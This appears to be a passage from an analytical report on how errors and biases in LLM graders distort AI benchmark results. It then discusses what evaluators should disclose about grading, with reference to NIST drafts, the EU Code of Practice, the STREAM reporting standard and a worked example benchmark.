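| Average accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Tasks that pass all five runs | 100% | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |

For a given overall error rate, 77% is the worst case, because errors spread evenly over tasks spoil the largest number of perfect records. Real graders' errors probably fall between these patterns. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had graders judge the same items repeatedly and found that the share of items on which they ever changed their verdict varied about 40-fold between graders. A Claude Haiku model changed its verdict on only about 0.4% of 5,000 cases over ten runs. Of all the items with changing verdicts, only about a quarter had a single run that differed, and the verdicts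 on the rest were more evenly split.

A grader that always makes the same mistake leaves measured consistency unchanged, as the last column of the table shows. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks. Accuracy was higher in every case on the 26 clean tasks than on all 50, but consistency wasn't reliably better. A wrong answer key fails an agent on every run, so the agent looks consistently wrong.

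The faulty tasks made agents look overconfident. For example, if an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and reports 90% confidence on each, but the answer key is wrong for 20 of the tasks it solved, the agent appears to succeed only 70% of the time and its confidence looks 20 points too high. Nearly all agents' confidence matched their results better on the clean tasks. Princeton University's comment to NIST suggests that benchmark errors can distort reliability measures more than accuracy. The comparison only partly supports this, because accuracy also changed a lot and consistency didn't. The clean tasks may also have been easier.

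Graders can also make a system look more dependable than it is. A system that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. If the grader marks 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate rises to 86%, and the measured chance of five successes in a row rises to 47%.

Repeated grading can correct random errors. If a grader with a 5% error rate made its errors independently on each reading, a majority of three readings would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the perfect system would pass all five runs on 96% of tasks instead of 77%. But when Yang and colleagues sampled the smallest Qwen3 model five times on LLMBar and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model usually repeated its mistakes.

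A person can check the failures of a highly dependable system without reading every answer. If the perfect system in the example ran 100 tasks five times each, the grader would mark about 25 of the 500 answers as failures. Regrading those 25 would show that the grader was wrong about all of them. Regrading only failures can raise the score but never lower it, so people should also grade some of the answers that passed.

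### Which claims survive a change of grader

Absolute error rates are the results least likely to stay the same when the grader changes. The two FACTS panels differ by 16 points on the same responses, and a grader that misreads one hedge in ten can more than double a hallucination rate. A claim such as "this model hallucinates 4% of the time" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the grader treats hedges and how often it makes mistakes.

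If the grader makes similar errors on every system, large gaps between systems are safer to trust than small ones. With the second FACTS panel, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about seven, well above the sampling error of about two points that the leaderboard gives for most models. A true gap of five points would appear as less than two and could easily disappear or reverse. With the first panel, even the 20-point gap would shrink to 2.5 points.

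Grader errors are more likely to change a ranking when the systems' scores are close. On AA-Omniscience, misreading a wrong answer as correct adds two to the difference between correct and incorrect answers, while misreading a hedge as wrong subtracts one. To account for Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5, the grader would have to mark Carbon's wrong answers correct on 3% of questions, or Claude's hedges wrong on 6%, without making similar mistakes for the other model. A third as many errors would account for Claude Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1. A grader with short reference answers may well be accurate enough to support the first ranking, but I am much less sure about the second.

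Showing that a system never fails requires a particularly accurate grader. Even if the system passes 1,000 runs, a lenient grader could have missed several failures. It is much easier to show that a system sometimes fails, because people need to confirm only one failure.

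## What evaluators should disclose about grading

When one model leads another by two points, readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the grader unless the evaluator explains how the grading worked. Several official documents now call for evaluators to disclose some of this information, but few are binding.

### Official guidance and its legal force

The main US document is a draft. On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until 31 March. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to the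 January draft. In November the same centre, under a new name, asked for comments on a separate draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for superintelligence, and uplift is the help that a model gives its user.)

The January draft's advice on reporting covers benchmarks in general, but much of it would help readers judge a grader. Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's suggestion to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It also endorses releasing transcripts, which the draft treats as an emerging practice. With the transcripts, another evaluator can regrade the answers. The Princeton researchers also used transcripts of simulated customer service to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, a pattern the final scores would not have shown.

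The International Network's guide recommends that evaluators compare a model grader with human graders, check its bias and calibration, and use the same grader and rubric for every model. They should keep the grader's logs, along with its version, prompts and settings. If they revise a rubric after seeing early answers, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. None of this advice requires them to publish these records, so they could follow all of it and still report only a score.

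The International Network also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine scores easily. Suppose a hospital wants to test how well a chatbot explains a diagnosis. A model can easily check whether the explanation mentions five facts, so the benchmark may count facts and ignore whether a frightened patient would understand them. Even a careful description of the grader wouldn't reveal this problem, so the evaluator would also have to disclose what the benchmark left out because it was hard to automate.

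STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has the most specific questions about grading. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts and cite older reporting standards as precedents, including CONSORT for clinical trials. Under STREAM, developers should explain how they created and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, developers should describe the graders, the process and how well the graders agreed. If a model graded them, developers should name it, describe any modifications and the grading process, and state whether anyone compared it with human or other model graders.

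The last question is weak as the summary checklist words it. A developer could answer it by admitting that nobody made a comparison, or by comparing two model graders that make the same mistakes. The checklist also has no separate question about whether the grader is related to the evaluated model, or whether human graders knew which model they were grading.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For grading, internal validity would presumably mean that higher scores reflect better answers and not a more lenient grader. External validity would mean that the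 grades still hold outside the test, and reproducibility would mean that another evaluator could repeat the grading and get the same result. A grader that always favours models from its own family could produce reproducible grades that lack internal and external validity. A developer could demonstrate all three properties to a regulator without publishing the evidence.

Government purchasing may give the voluntary guidance more force in the United States. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's centre will help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, to test AI models. The two plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt. The GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would let the government evaluate vendors' systems for bias, truthfulness and safety, which would give companies that want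 federal contracts a reason to follow the checklists. But the GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about what its rubric would look like or whether it would publish the results.

Formal technical standards are a slower route. NIST submits some of its early drafts as proposals to the organisations that write these standards, and one of the first two drafts covers AI testing. The text will probably change in the process.

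### An audit of three model reports

In the spring of 2025, shortly before STREAM was published, developers disclosed much less than it asks for. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled any disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

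STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and model graders, so the audit counted 23. Claude's report at least partly met 11 of 23 for its best-documented benchmark, and Gemini's met at most 5 of the 19 that applied. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. If each company had copied the best practice in the other reports, it could have at least partly met 16 criteria. Together, the three reports fully met only eight criteria, even counting those met for only one benchmark. None included an example question or specified what result would have changed its conclusions.

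These totals also cover prompting, threat models and human baselines, so a report could score fairly well while disclosing little about its grader. The sample is small, and the researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Other companies probably disclosed less, though practice may have improved since.

One of the audit's examples shows that readers can know how a test was scored and still not realise that an easier format might hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported using virology questions with a single correct choice, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the test, later published a harder method that requires the model to identify every correct choice. Under that method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

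### A disclosure list

The official documents leave out some of the problems that most often distort grades. A fuller list would include the following.

| What to disclose | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The grader's exact version, provider and settings | A score that changed because the grader did |
| The full prompt and rubric, and what happens to unreadable verdicts | Lenient criteria, or a default that favours one model |
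| Whether the grader is related to an evaluated model, or helped to train it or select its outputs | Self-preference, family preference and circular scoring |
| Who wrote the reference answers and rubric, and whether a model helped | An answer key that repeats the grader's misconceptions |
| How many outputs people graded from each model, and how the evaluator chose them | A human sample that is too small or too easy |
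| The human graders' expertise, what they knew about each output, and how well they agreed before any discussion | Unqualified graders, bias for or against a named model, or vague criteria |
| Whether the human graders saw or used a model's suggestions | Agreement that comes from deference |
| The grader's sensitivity and specificity for each evaluated model | Leniency towards one model |
| Any change to the grader, prompt, rubric or sample during the study | Choices that helped a preferred result |

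A model's name is rarely enough to identify a grader. The International Network notes that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it. A grader's verdicts can also vary from run to run, even at a temperature of zero.

The grader may also become unavailable partway through a study. The US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) counted this among its main practical difficulties when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different areas. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA therefore asks for written plans for replacing a grader. An evaluator who has to switch graders should say which answers each one scored.

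A published prompt can also differ from what a model received. NFHA's staff checked the raw data by hand and found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. If a template fails to insert the reference answer, for instance, the grader will still return a score. The fault would be visible in the logs but not in the prompt printed in the paper's appendix.

Evaluators who don't know whether a grader wrote some of an evaluated model's training data should say so. Otherwise, readers may assume that the evaluators have ruled out that risk.

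Evaluators should also explain how they combined the human grades. They usually collect several human ratings of each output and merge them into one label (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*). The merging rule can change a model grader's measured error rates. If two out of three lawyers accept an answer, it counts as good under a majority rule but bad under a rule that requires unanimity, so a model grader that passes it is marked wrong only under the unanimity rule.

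If evaluators adjusted the grader's prompt until its grades matched a set of human grades, they should measure its error rates on a different set, because otherwise the grader will look more accurate than it is. Evaluators should also report how often the grader's verdict changes when it grades the same answer again. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) observes that existing evidence gives little guidance on whether graders fail because their scores are unstable, which repeated grading can help with, or because their scores differ from people's.

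### A poor statement and an adequate one

Suppose evaluators invent a benchmark called TenantQA, with 1,000 questions about housing law, and use it to compare two models. A poor disclosure might read:

> An LLM judge scored all answers. We validated it against legal experts and found strong agreement (87%). Model B scored highest at 86%, ahead of Model A at 82%.

An adequate one for the same study would be longer:

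> Grader G (version of 14 May 2026) marked each answer as pass or fail. We ran it at temperature 0 on its developer's own service, and we publish the prompt, rubric and settings. Grader G's developer also makes Model B. We don't know whether Model A or Model B was trained on Grader G's output. Two housing lawyers wrote the reference answers without AI. Two other housing lawyers graded a random sample of 200 answers from each model. They worked separately, without seeing the models' names or the grader's verdicts, and we asked them not to use AI. They agreed on 91% of the answers (kappa 0.74), and a third lawyer decided the rest under the same conditions. We revised the rubric only once, after a pilot with 40 other questions and before the main study. We corrected each model's score using the lawyers' grades for that model. The 95% interval for Model A's lead runs from about −3 to 13 points,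 so we do not rank the two models.

The evaluators would print the results next to it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader passed | 82% | 86% |
| Good answers passed, in the human sample | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 150 (96%) |
| Bad answers failed, in the human sample | 28 of 40 (70%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Corrected score | 80% ± 5 | 75% ± 6 |

The figures in the poor statement are correct. The grader agreed with the lawyers on about 87% of the 400 answers. But that average doesn't show that the grader missed more than half of Model B's bad answers, so a reader would conclude that B was the better model. The lawyers' grades suggest that A may be better, though 400 answers are too few to be sure.

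### Disclosure doesn't remove the bias

Publishing a grader's error rates is a much stronger disclosure than naming the grader. A reader who knows only that the grader and Model B come from the same company can suspect that B's score is too high, but can't tell whether it is one point too high or 11. Estimating the size of the error requires the human sample. For example, readers can't tell from Anthropic's admission that Claude rated its own share of the company's research how far the 26% figure might be off.

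If the evaluators also publish the models' answers, readers can regrade them. At the prices in RAND's essay experiment, a model could regrade all 2,000 TenantQA answers for about $8. If an unrelated grader put Model A first instead of Model B, readers would learn that the ranking depends on the grader. They would learn less if the two graders agreed, because both might share a bias.

Most people who see a score never read the methods. A news story or a company's advertisement would probably say that Model B scored 86%, without the explanation. Evaluators who know a score is too high should therefore make the corrected figure their headline result. An inflated score with an honest footnote would still mislead most readers.

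Disclosure also relies on the evaluator's honesty. A company could try five graders, pick the one that ranks its own product first, and describe that grader accurately. Preregistration makes this harder because evaluators commit to their methods before they collect data, and the International Network lists it as best practice. But it can't stop a company from running private trials beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, which a longer disclosure form would not have prevented. When a company has a lot to gain from a score, an outsider needs access to the answers and the grader.

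The best argument for disclosure may be that it changes what evaluators do before they publish. Anyone who has to report specificity for each model must first have people grade some bad answers from each. The TenantQA evaluators would then have seen the 44% and could have chosen a different grader. Whether reporting standards change behaviour in this way is uncertain. The audit by Reed and colleagues can't show whether they do, because it covered reports published before STREAM.

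### The cost to small evaluators

Most of the items on the list take almost no work to disclose, because the evaluator already knows which grader and prompt it used and who wrote the reference answers. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template that should make the writing even quicker. Grading the human sample takes much longer. At ten minutes per answer, two lawyers who each grade all 400 answers in the TenantQA sample would need 133 hours between them, plus the time the third lawyer needs to settle any disputes.

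A university group or a small charity may not be able to pay for that. The International Network acknowledges that some evaluators will have to prioritise, and says it is an open question which practices should come first. A reasonable order would be to first publish the information that costs nothing to disclose, then save every answer and verdict so that others can check them later, and finally spend any remaining money on human grades for all the evaluated models.

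A smaller sample makes the estimate of grader bias less precise. In the TenantQA study, the grader overrated Model B by nine points more than Model A, with a margin of error of seven points. Having one lawyer grade 100 answers from each model would take 33 hours, but the margin of error on the same difference would be about ten points. The evaluators could no longer be confident that the grader favoured B, and they couldn't measure whether a second lawyer agreed with the first.

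Small independent evaluators could still publish useful results if they limited their claims. For example, they could report that a model often gives tenants dangerous advice, rather than rank two similar models. Requiring a large human sample from all evaluators could drive the small ones out and leave more of the testing to the companies that make the models. That seems worse than accepting a small sample with an accurately reported margin of error.

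### When the test questions are secret

Evaluators have good reason to keep test questions private, because developers may train on published ones, deliberately or by accident. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on hidden data for this reason. Scale AI, which works with NIST's centre, gives the same reason for withholding its chemistry benchmark DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions and that the best models answer about 67% of them correctly. Outsiders can't check this figure by reading the questions and regrading the answers.

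Evaluators who keep their questions secret should still disclose the grader's version and error rates, the size of the human sample and the graders' qualifications, since none of these reveals a question. They can usually publish the general grading prompt too. Reference answers and rubrics for individual questions have to stay hidden, but a single example would tell readers a lot. Reed and colleagues criticise Anthropic's description of a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge because readers couldn't tell whether it required recalling facts or making plans. They argue that one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, could have made this clear without spoiling the test.

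If evaluators publish the grading prompt, a developer could train a model specifically to score well with that grader. Evaluators could release the prompt only after they have collected the answers, and change it before the next round. Changing the prompt would make scores from different rounds harder to compare, unless evaluators regraded some old answers with the new prompt.

When information is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The body could regrade a random sample of the hidden answers and publish the grader's error rates, since a statement that it "reviewed the methodology" would be worth little. The evaluator would have to let it publish unfavourable numbers, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that companies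 may resist.

Using a commercial model as a grader can also compromise a test's secrecy. Each grading request sends the question, and often the reference answer, to the grader's developer. If that developer also makes one of the models under test, it has received part of the answer key. A contract that forbids storing or training on the requests reduces this risk, and running an open-weight grader on the evaluator's own computers avoids it. An evaluator who claims that a test is private should therefore disclose where the grader ran and who could see what it received.
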